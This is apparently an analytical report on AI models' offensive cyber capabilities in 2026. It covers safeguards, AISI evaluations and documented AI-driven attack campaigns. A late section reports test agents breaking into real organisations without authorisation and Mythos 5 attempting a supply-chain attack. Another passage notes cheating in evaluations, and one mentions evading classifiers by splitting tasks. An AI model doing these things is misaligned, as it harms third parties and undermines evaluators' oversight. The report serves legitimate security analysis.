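Classifiers check requests to Fable 5 for several sensitive topics, including cybersecurity. When they detect one, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Fable 5 can also be set to refuse such requests, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on DeepLearning.AI. The model's weights have cyber capabilities that the classifiers keep users from reaching, although the title of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the model as lacking them.

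Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development, but only modestly higher than Mythos Preview. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, because the classifiers caught the test questions and Opus 4.8 answered them instead. Anthropic's own staff, the British AI Security Institute and participants in a bug bounty (a scheme that pays people who find weaknesses) tested the cyber safeguards, and Anthropic then judged that breaking them was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

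A classifier that responds to the topic rather than the user's intentions would react to a request to exploit a server even if the user posed as a security professional, as the operators of the espionage campaign had. But honest defenders also trigger it, and an attacker might get past it by dividing the work into pieces that look like ordinary programming.

The fallback also depends on Opus 4.8 being safe enough to answer the questions that Fable 5 is blocked from answering. Anthropic argued that a user whose request triggers the classifiers gets roughly what the older model already offered. It did not claim that Opus 4.8 was useless to an attacker. Like other safeguards, the classifiers would not work against someone who had stolen the weights.

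Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page in a software company's documentation, says that access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stopped on 12 June after a US export-control directive. Access to Fable 5 had probably resumed by late July, when Anthropic again described it as its most capable general-access model.

### Opus 5 and the models of September

Anthropic released its next general model, Claude Opus 5, on 24 July. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 placed its cyber capabilities above those of Opus 4.8 and below those of Mythos 5. Opus 5 had become better at finding vulnerabilities but was substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Anthropic had not trained Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks and attributed its skill to general progress.

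Opus 5 had the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that Anthropic now let every user search source code for vulnerabilities. It still blocked searches of compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute commercial software. This distinction makes sense for commercial products, because the owner has the source code and an attacker usually does not. It gives less protection to open-source software, whose code anyone can read, including OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux, where Mythos Preview made its best-known discoveries. For open-source software, Anthropic depends more on the model's weakness at writing exploits and on the classifiers that block such work. Anthropic therefore still relied on a limited claim of inability, although the release otherwise relied on safeguards.

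In September, Anthropic said Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it had released. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost every cyber test in the new models' system card, including the Firefox exercise.

### Verified defenders

As the classifiers spread to general models, they also blocked legitimate security work. Anthropic had anticipated this in April and promised a Cyber Verification Program for affected professionals. On 6 October it launched an expanded version with three tiers. Security teams apply for the tier that suits their work, and those that qualify get advanced cyber capabilities with fewer blocks. Every tier includes Anthropic's most capable models, among them Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic moved Glasswing members to the Specialized Access tier.

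In April, Anthropic protected the public mainly by limiting Mythos Preview to about fifty organisations it had chosen. By October, any qualifying security team could apply for its strongest models, and the access tiers differed in what a team could do with them. This helps smaller defenders, who had little chance of joining Glasswing, but Anthropic now has to verify many more applicants, any of whom could be dishonest or have their account stolen. OpenAI faced much the same problem with its trusted-access programmes.

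### Google, Meta and xAI

Google gave a warning before Anthropic did, when Gemini 2.5 Pro passed Google's alert threshold for cyber uplift in 2025. Unlike Anthropic, Google had also decided in advance how a cyber finding would affect a release, because its framework required a safety case at the critical levels.

Google joined Project Glasswing, which shows that it thought a rival's model, Mythos Preview, could help secure its own software. Google also offered the model to other participants through its cloud service. Neither action shows whether a later Gemini model reached a critical level. The project also included JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which don't develop frontier models.

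Meta and xAI were not among the launch partners. Their absence does not show what they have concluded about their own models, because Anthropic chose partners based on the software they maintain and did not name most of the other organisations with access.

### The conclusions side by side

The grounds for release in this table are the ones each developer gave or clearly relied on at the time.

| Developer | Date | Model | Conclusion on cyber | Ground for release |
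|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | o3 | Below High | Inability |
| Google | 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Past the alert threshold for uplift, below both critical levels | No critical level reached, so no safety case required |
| Anthropic | November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | No catastrophically risky capabilities | Implicit inability; no formal cyber threshold |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High not ruled out | Refusals, monitoring, trusted access |
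| Anthropic | February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Useful to attackers and defenders; tests saturated | No formal cyber threshold; added detection and possible blocking |
| Anthropic | April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Finds and exploits zero-days with minimal guidance | No general release; chosen partners, with monitoring |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | Fable 5 | Same underlying model as Mythos 5 | Classifiers that pass cyber requests to Opus 4.8 |
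| Anthropic | June 2026 | Mythos 5 | Modestly above Mythos Preview | Trusted partners only |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Opus 5 | Between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5; weaker at exploits than at finding flaws | Fable 5's safeguards, with source-code searches allowed |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Stronger safeguards; advanced cyber functions restricted |

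## How good have models become at finding and exploiting software flaws?

The developers ran most of the tests behind these conclusions themselves, and each compared its new model mainly with its own earlier models. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models from several companies on the same cyber tasks since 2023. AISI doesn't sell models, but it depends on developers for access before release.

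AISI's first trends report, published in December 2025, found that the best models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from under 10% two years earlier, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. In 2025 a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time, one that might require ten years of human experience. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that by April 2026 Mythos Preview was succeeding on 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives figures from a later round of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a gap within the margin of error.

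### Measuring ability in hours

AISI also estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, explains the method. AISI uses a suite of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness. Each task's length is the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then measures a model's success rate across the suite and estimates the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time.

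The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes, which means that the model would succeed four times in five on tasks that take an expert that long, provided the tasks resemble those in the suite.

AISI estimates how fast the horizon is growing by fitting an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months, or grew a little under threefold a year. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. The February estimate does not depend heavily on any one model, since leaving out each in turn gave between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a research non-profit that measures the same horizon for software engineering.

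Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. If horizons had doubled every 4.7 months, they would have grown from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in September 2025 to roughly 40 minutes by April 2026. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the suite's six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them.

These results don't show how far above the trend the two models were. AISI's longest task is 12 hours, so a model that passes every task could have a horizon of 15 hours or 50. There were also only six long tasks, and few experts were timed on them, so a slightly different choice of tasks could have changed the estimate considerably. AISI considered it unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

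AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep old and new results comparable, and because the newest models would otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. But attackers have no such limit, and recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones did. In a later post, AISI reported that raising the limit changes both a model's measured capability and the apparent rate of progress at the frontier. The 4.7-month doubling time therefore depends partly on the test's settings.

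Some errors could make the models look better than they are. Tasks that take people a long time are not always hard for a model, which may read through a large program in a few minutes when a person would need all day. In July, AISI also reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that reaches the answer by an unintended route may not have the skill the task was designed to test. But finding such a route is sometimes part of hacking, so testers have to read the logs to tell cheating from skill.

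### The simulated network

AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones to test whole intrusions instead of isolated skills. It simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to control of the entire network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. Its seven unsuccessful attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Mythos Preview improved mostly by sometimes getting past the points where Opus 4.6 stopped.

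AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview, which completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10, but with so few attempts, the difference could easily be chance. Results on Cooling Tower, a second range based on industrial control systems, are better evidence that the newer checkpoint had improved. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had never completed it. However, the earlier checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, not on the industrial equipment.

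The Last Ones is easier than a real company's network in several ways. The attacker starts with access to the network, and the designers have planted a chain of vulnerabilities that leads to the final objective. The network has no active defenders or defensive software, and a model isn't penalised for setting off alerts that would get a real intruder thrown out. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had obtained access. Many organisations have networks like that, but the test did not measure what the model could do against well-defended ones.

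By the summer, the range was almost too easy to be a useful test. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 almost completed the full simulation, and that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, reached about the level of Claude Opus 4.5. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's monitoring. An attempt using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight.

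AISI estimated in July that these two open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warned that the estimate cannot be used to predict whether open models will repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, a developer's safeguards on its own model will protect the public from a given level of capability for only a few months.

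### A hardened network

AISI had said in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy, and it spent five months building a harder one, called Zero Energy. It expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had both solved it.

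Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. The network has separately managed sections for the main business, administration and research. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators and software that monitors each computer for attacks. Unlike the designers of The Last Ones, the builders planted no route to the goal.

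Each model started without login credentials on a machine loaded with hacking tools. It was told only to obtain the stored, scrambled form of the password for the research section's administrator account. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had nearly completed The Last Ones, failed every time.

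The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. In the inability template that Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024, even the least skilled attacker has a budget of $1,000, enough for several attempts. Access would have been a bigger obstacle than cost, because AISI tested both models with their safeguards switched off.

How the models succeeded may matter more than how often they did. They formed hypotheses about how the network's services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Help Net Security reports that AISI had not seen such behaviour on any earlier range. The public evidence for OpenAI's Critical rating in September included no trial against a defended company network, and these results partly fill that gap. But nobody was looking for the models, so Zero Energy did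 not test whether they could stay hidden.

The range was also less secure than AISI intended. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI had also switched off a group of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, including one that makes it harder to steal credentials from a computer's memory. The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards, and the network had no cloud services, real users or old, forgotten systems.

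Some of these differences made the task easier than a real attack, but others may have made it harder. Old systems and careless users, for example, give an attacker more ways into a real network. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He also warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves.

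The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right about the models but less clearly right about the threat to a company, because no one was defending the network in the tests, and an attacker may achieve less against a team that responds.

### Flaws in real software

Testing models on software that people use avoids one weakness of ranges, which is that they are built as tests. But counts of the flaws that AI has found are hard to compare, because a count may include every flaw a model reported or only those that the software's maintainers confirmed, that have an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, or for which somebody has built a working exploit. Each of these narrower counts is usually much smaller than the number of reports.

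The first counts of vulnerabilities found by AI were small. In August 2025, Google announced that its Big Sleep agent had reported its first 20 vulnerabilities, mostly in open-source software. When OpenAI introduced Aardvark that October, ten of the flaws it had found in open-source projects had received CVE identifiers. Six months later, Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands, but this count used a looser standard, since outsiders had only a cryptographic hash for most of those flaws.

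Public reporting of vulnerabilities has increased. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) describes figures that the research organisation Epoch AI compiled from large technology companies and open-source projects. A few years ago, these companies and projects might together have reported a couple of dozen critical vulnerabilities in a month. By October 2026, they typically reported about 600 a month. The totals include flaws found without AI, and they would also rise if more people looked for flaws or if maintainers rated more of them as critical. Still, the growth is so large that AI is probably responsible for much of it.

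According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, one of the zero-days the model found in testing was a flaw in how a widely used open-source database handles memory. The model then wrote an exploit that could run an attacker's code on the database server. The flaw affected several versions, including the newest at the time of the test. Irregular did not name the database because some servers might still be vulnerable.

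The best-documented case so far concerns PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released fixes for two vulnerabilities, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take control of a web server without a password. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that their severity is up to 9.2 on the standard ten-point scale and that at least one affected every version of PHP from the past decade.

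AI did not discover the underlying weakness. According to Sundararajan in *Black October*, researchers had suggested as early as 2004 that such an attack might be possible, but could not make one work. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, admitted that its security team had known about the problem since at least 2024. The Los Angeles Times article *How AI helped expose critical flaws in the code powering most websites* (2026) reports that the team had considered several fixes, each with drawbacks, and that work stalled because the flaws seemed impractical to exploit.

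The problem arises when PHP runs out of memory while building a piece of data. PHP then jumps straight to its clean-up routine, which treats the half-built data as complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. Using this kind of error to take control of a server is laborious, and the attacker needs to know exactly which build of PHP the server runs.

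The security firm Calif built working exploits in early August, using OpenAI's models and its own researchers' expertise. OpenAI and Wiz, a security company owned by Google, later found the flaws independently with AI tools. Sagi Tzadik of Wiz said the bug had remained unfixed because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one". His remark makes the model sound more independent than Calif's account does. Ryan Austin, a Calif researcher, cautioned that no model finds every bug with simple prompts, according to The Vanguard USA. Nobody has published a comparison that separates the experts' contribution from the model's.

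Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* reports that decoy servers later recorded attackers running code through the flaws, so the exploits did work outside the laboratory. The case supports the suggestion from Anthropic's Firefox test in April that the largest recent gain is in turning known errors into working attacks. This changes the value of old bug reports, because maintainers often postpone a repair when an error seems impossible to exploit, and those decisions assumed a human attacker with limited time.

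Defenders can use the same ability if they have enough people to act on the results. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. Tom's Hardware reports that 73% of PHP installations were running versions that no longer received active support. On those servers, the flaws may remain publicly known but unpatched for years.

AI can also help show that some kinds of flaw are absent. In October, Anthropic announced that it had checked more than 100 open-source libraries with formal verification, which means specifying mathematically what a program should do and then trying to prove that it always does so. According to Sundararajan, Anthropic reported bugs that trillions of ordinary test runs had missed. A proof covers only the properties someone thought to specify, so it would not rule out every attack.

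### False reports and exploits that do not work

While the best systems were finding real flaws, many people were using AI to produce reports of flaws that did not exist. The project that develops curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, received so many in 2025 that its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complained publicly. By July, only about 5% of that year's security reports had described a genuine vulnerability, and he judged about 20% to be AI "slop". Volunteers had to read every report, because a false one can look genuine until someone who knows the code examines it. In January 2026, the project announced that it would stop paying rewards for reports.

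Stenberg's project also benefited from AI tools. In the autumn of 2025, a researcher sent it a long list of possible errors he had found with them, which led to about 50 fixes, mostly for minor bugs. He had selected and checked the errors before sending them, which many of the other reporters apparently had not done.

Many AI-generated exploits also don't work. After a serious flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, became public on 3 December 2025, people posted hundreds of supposed exploits on the code-sharing site GitHub. VulnCheck, a company that catalogues exploits, reviewed them by hand, and within a week it had approved 128 and blocked 127. It found that the first wave was almost entirely useless AI-generated code. That changed on the afternoon of 4 December, when someone using the name maple3142 published a working exploit and others began to build on it.

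VulnCheck's *Death by 20k PoCs* reviews why VulnCheck rejects supposed exploits. The most common reason is that they contain no exploit code, and many of these entries are AI-written summaries. The second most common is that the code is an AI-generated fake that does not do what its author claims.

Non-functional exploits were still a problem in October 2026, even though models had become far better since the React flaw became public. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* reports that hundreds of them appeared online after the two PHP fixes, and that security researchers had to check each one.

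These failures are weak evidence about what the best models can do, because most people who post untested code have probably made one request to whatever model was at hand. Even an unreliable model can be useful to someone with a copy of the target to test against, since little is lost when an attempt fails. Without a way to test, the user of a model that is wrong nine times in ten is left with nine false reports for every true one. The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign had a milder version of this problem when Claude invented credentials.

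Because some reports are false, a count of "vulnerabilities found by AI" means little until someone has confirmed the vulnerabilities. False reports also take time from the people who must repair the real flaws. A defender who tries a non-working exploit and sees it fail may wrongly conclude that the server is safe.

### When tests reached real systems

In 2026, models also broke into systems that nobody had set up for them to attack. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cyber test in July, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems during separate tests. During a routine AISI evaluation, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October, AISI published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that the victims get from someone else).

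These incidents answer the objection that success on simulated ranges might not carry over to production systems, the ones an organisation relies on for its daily work, because at least some of it did. They do not provide a success rate, because nobody chose the targets as a fair sample or set out to count the failures. The organisations that models got into may have been unusually easy to attack.

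These incidents are also not misuse, which requires a person who uses a model to cause harm. The people running the tests wanted to measure the models. The incidents are evidence of how the models behave and how well the testers contained them. They show that the models could break into real systems, but not that a criminal could have gotten the same help from a released model with its safeguards on.

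## What attacks using AI have been documented since, and how much did the AI do?

By the summer of 2026, criminals, spies and at least one political activist were using Claude much as GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, had used it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber operations, AI agents carried out or coordinated attacks, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic warned that it had selected its most notable cases, so they are poor evidence of what an average attacker does.

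Anthropic sees only what its customers ask Claude to do. In the autumn, other investigators found servers that attackers had left open to the internet. Such a server can reveal much more of an operation, including which other companies' models the attacker used, but only careless attackers leave one open.

### A Russian-speaking espionage operator

Anthropic gave the label GTG-20006 to an actor whose methods and targets it considered consistent with Russian state espionage. Public reporting had linked the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. One operator was a Russian speaker who called himself "JackPoterz". Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and companies in the drone industry.

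The operator used AI at every stage. Automated workflows researched and registered web addresses for phishing (messages that trick people into giving up access), set up the servers, sent the emails and watched for victims who responded. In the main technique, victims unknowingly approved the operator's access to their email through a genuine sign-in page. Claude also ran commands on victims' systems, collected credentials and moved through their networks, but Anthropic wrote that the operator directed these actions.

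The operator had also automated the upkeep of the malware. AI agents checked whether security products recognised it and, if any did, altered and rebuilt it until none did. Normally, each new detection slows a spy down, because someone has to rewrite the tool. Anthropic argued that, "at least in theory", attackers using AI could now change their tools faster than defenders can update their detections. It did not say how long a rebuild took.

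People chose the targets and designed the workflows. In the phishing operation, the operator's main remaining job was to revise the written instructions that Claude Code followed.

According to Anthropic, the operator took email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. The operator also stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

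Anthropic is the only source for most of this. The exception is an operation against hotel guests, in which the operator broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used them to deliver malware. Microsoft had described that method in its own report in July, which supports Anthropic's account of the intrusion, but Anthropic's records are still the only source for how Claude and the operator divided the work.

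### The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to leak it unless the victim pays. Anthropic banned several groups of accounts that it suspected ShinyHunters affiliates were running, and tracked them together as GTG-50014.

Most of their intrusions began with already exposed credentials. One French-speaking operator used ten rented cloud servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search their code for passwords and access keys developers had left there. This part needed little AI because the scanner, TruffleHog, is a standard tool that works without a language model.

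AI contributed more once the criminals were inside a system. An operator would give Claude a general goal, such as using a stolen credential or retrieving a certain kind of data. Claude then examined the system, wrote and ran scripts, summarised the results and continued until it finished. Anthropic found that operators very often did not understand the systems they were stealing from and left the details to the AI.

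An affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. The affiliate also spent about 34 hours copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens covering over 40 companies. Anthropic wrote that AI agents did "nearly all of the work". In another case, the attackers started with one stolen developer token and gained full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

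The evidence of damage varies from victim to victim. Anthropic stated that the criminals took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to force a payment. At an airline, they reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records, but access alone does not show that they copied the records. Anthropic also reported, without confirming it, the criminals' claim that they could remotely control electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. It did not name the victims.

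### The Cairn hacker

In October 2026, Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found about two dozen open control panels for Cairn, a free platform that coordinates AI agents. Criminals were using the panels to run attacks, which Fagerland could watch. He gave his report to Reuters, and NDTV carried the Reuters story.

The most active user was a Chinese-speaking hacker who began attacking online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan on 25 September. Within about three weeks, the hacker's agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and breached more than 100. A successful intrusion typically took around 23 hours. The hacker's instructions, which outlined preferred tactics, were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. Fagerland said the agents needed no supervision after that.

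In one intrusion, the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application. They searched public records for related systems, found a control panel and discovered a subtle flaw in how it processed data. After hours of trial and error, they reported using the flaw to run commands on the server. Fagerland, who has worked in security for almost thirty years, said such a solution was not easy to find.

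Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, or about $50 for each successful break-in. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026) adds that the average attack project, including those that failed or stopped early, cost about $5. At that price, 1,200 attempts would cost $6,000, which is close to Fagerland's estimate. Neither figure includes the hacker's time or the cost of servers.

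*Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts* puts NorForge's average success rate at only about 10% across three groups of Cairn users. Each attempt cost about $5, so the hacker could afford the failures.

The count of 100 breaches calls for some caution because it comes mainly from the agents' own records, and in the 2025 espionage campaign Claude reported credentials that did not work. Reuters independently reviewed the hacker's activity and contacted victims it identified, at least four of which support the account. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, confirmed an attack on a separate product support site. Deere, the farm equipment maker, said it had taken remedial action and saw no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information. Two smaller businesses also acknowledged break-ins, while the engine maker Cummins was still investigating a possible attack on a supplier's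 site. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took, if any.

### The server that turned patches into attacks

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026) describes another open server. It contained a multi-agent system called exploit_agent, which the operator had connected to several commercial and locally run models.

The system exploited n-days, flaws that the software's maker had already fixed. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports that exploit_agent compared the code of popular web applications before and after each fix, worked out what the maker had changed and wrote an exploit. It then launched the exploit at websites that still ran the old version, without human approval.

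Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both the discovery and the exploitation of vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop". Somebody still had to build the system, supply it with models and choose what kind of software it would examine. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords and installing webshells, small hidden programs that let an intruder send commands to a web server. Google's claim of full autonomy does not cover what happened after a break-in.

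A Russian comment in one of the configuration files described the model keys as keys for an "exploit_agent pilot", which suggests the operator was still testing the system. Google found victims' data on the server and signs of interest in French media, entertainment and education websites, Help Net Security reports. The operation had probably done some harm, but the stolen data does not show which thefts began with exploit_agent. Google did not say who was behind the operation.

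Google's "first" refers to its own observations. In early November, a Google analyst had said there was no evidence yet of hacking with humans entirely out of the loop, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. But Fagerland had already described something close to that in October. Outpost24's *Agentic AI Security Risks* (2026) mentions that in July the security company Sysdig documented what it believed was the first ransomware operation that a language model had carried out from start to finish. These claims define autonomy differently, so asking which was first means little.

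Some early attempts at autonomous attacks went badly. Softprom's *AI-Agent Cyberattacks* (2026) summarises a case from May 2026 that the research team Unit 42 reconstructed. An attacker connected a DeepSeek model to an open-source agent, which then scanned, selected and attacked about 460 targets after a single command. Most of the attacks failed, but Unit 42 confirmed data theft from three network devices and the ability to run commands on 11 other systems.

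### ARTEX and the FBI's alert

On 13 November, three days before Google's report, the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, an open-source agent framework for testing an organisation's defences. Its developer had published it in July and withdrew it on 8 October after criminals abused it, but copies and a paid edition were still circulating. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that attackers had used it since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals, manufacturers and others. Some gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

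The largest number in the alert comes from an attack on customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a backup service. The attackers tried to sign in at more than 2,250 organisations, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026). The security company Huntress identified at least 162 that they had compromised, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026). Some news reports misread the larger figure as the number of organisations whose Microsoft 365 environments the attackers had accessed.

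The FBI also cited attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of roughly 67,000 people. In a separate South Korean case, police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations. iAfrica reports that the gang stole about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX.

*VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), by the security company CrowdStrike, describes the broadest espionage campaign. Vapor Panda is CrowdStrike's name for a China-linked group. Over 11 days in October, a single ARTEX controller directed attacks on more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries and American defence and semiconductor companies.

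CrowdStrike confirmed in its report that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations, but it told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 were compromised. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the higher figure also includes organisations where CrowdStrike saw evidence of a successful intrusion but had only moderate confidence in it. Nine is therefore the safer minimum, and 140 is an estimate. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that CrowdStrike's report cites no confirmation from a government or a victim.

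Vapor Panda's operators remained involved. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in which a person gave the agent orders in Chinese at decision points, such as to extract administrators' passwords or find computers without CrowdStrike's security software. The agent did skilled work in an attack on a Greek government body, but it started from a 2022 file, supplied by the operator, that contained the mail server's authentication keys. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes how the agent used the keys to forge an administrator's login and read mailboxes.

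Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that a human hacker typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. These rates measure how active the agents were, not how much they achieved, because an agent may send hundreds of useless commands where an expert would need only one.

In another campaign, against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, it is unusually clear which steps were done by people and which by AI. The security company Kaspersky found that the attackers broke in by hand, looked around for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. They then installed an agent based on CyberStrikeAI, another open-source framework. Within two minutes, the agent had set up a way to get back in. It spent about five hours mapping the network. A few days later, it moved to other machines, stole credentials and exported a database, all in less than an hour. Going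 from installing the agent to controlling administrators' accounts took three to four days. A skilled human team might have done the same, but it would have been occupied with this one victim, whereas the agent left its owner free to do other things.

### Counting the attacks

Individual cases cannot show how common this kind of attack is. Guru and colleagues' study of 832 banned accounts covers Claude's misuse more broadly, from March 2025 to March 2026. Of those accounts, 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malware, and only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement. Most attackers were still using the model to prepare for an attack rather than to act inside a victim's network.

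The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Over the same period, attackers used Claude less for building tools and more for tasks such as listing the accounts on a network they had already entered. Guru and colleagues concluded that attackers were moving towards live operations, but acknowledged that better detection might explain part of the rise.

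The sample may also have distorted these percentages. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough recorded detail to classify, which probably favours people who did a lot with Claude. But Anthropic bans attackers when it catches them, so some of the 832 may have lost their accounts before they reached lateral movement. The risk ratings depend on Anthropic's own scale.

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online catalogue, draws on many more sources. By 17 November 2026 it listed 289 operations since 2023 in which, according to published reports, attackers used AI or were credibly suspected of using it. The catalogue separates cases in which AI only assisted a person from those in which it did some of the attack work itself. AI did attack work in none of the 27 cases from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025 (16%) and 79 of the 177 from 2026 (45%).

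The catalogue grades the evidence that AI was involved. A case is "confirmed" if the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that attackers used AI and has direct evidence, such as recovered prompts. It is "strong" if a credible security firm or agency infers the use of AI from traces, such as the style of the code. It is "suspected" if the evidence is weak, second-hand or relies on the attacker's own claims. Of the 289 cases, 146 are confirmed, 110 strong and 33 suspected. But only 57 were reported by two or more independent publishers, so even a confirmed case often depends on one company's account.

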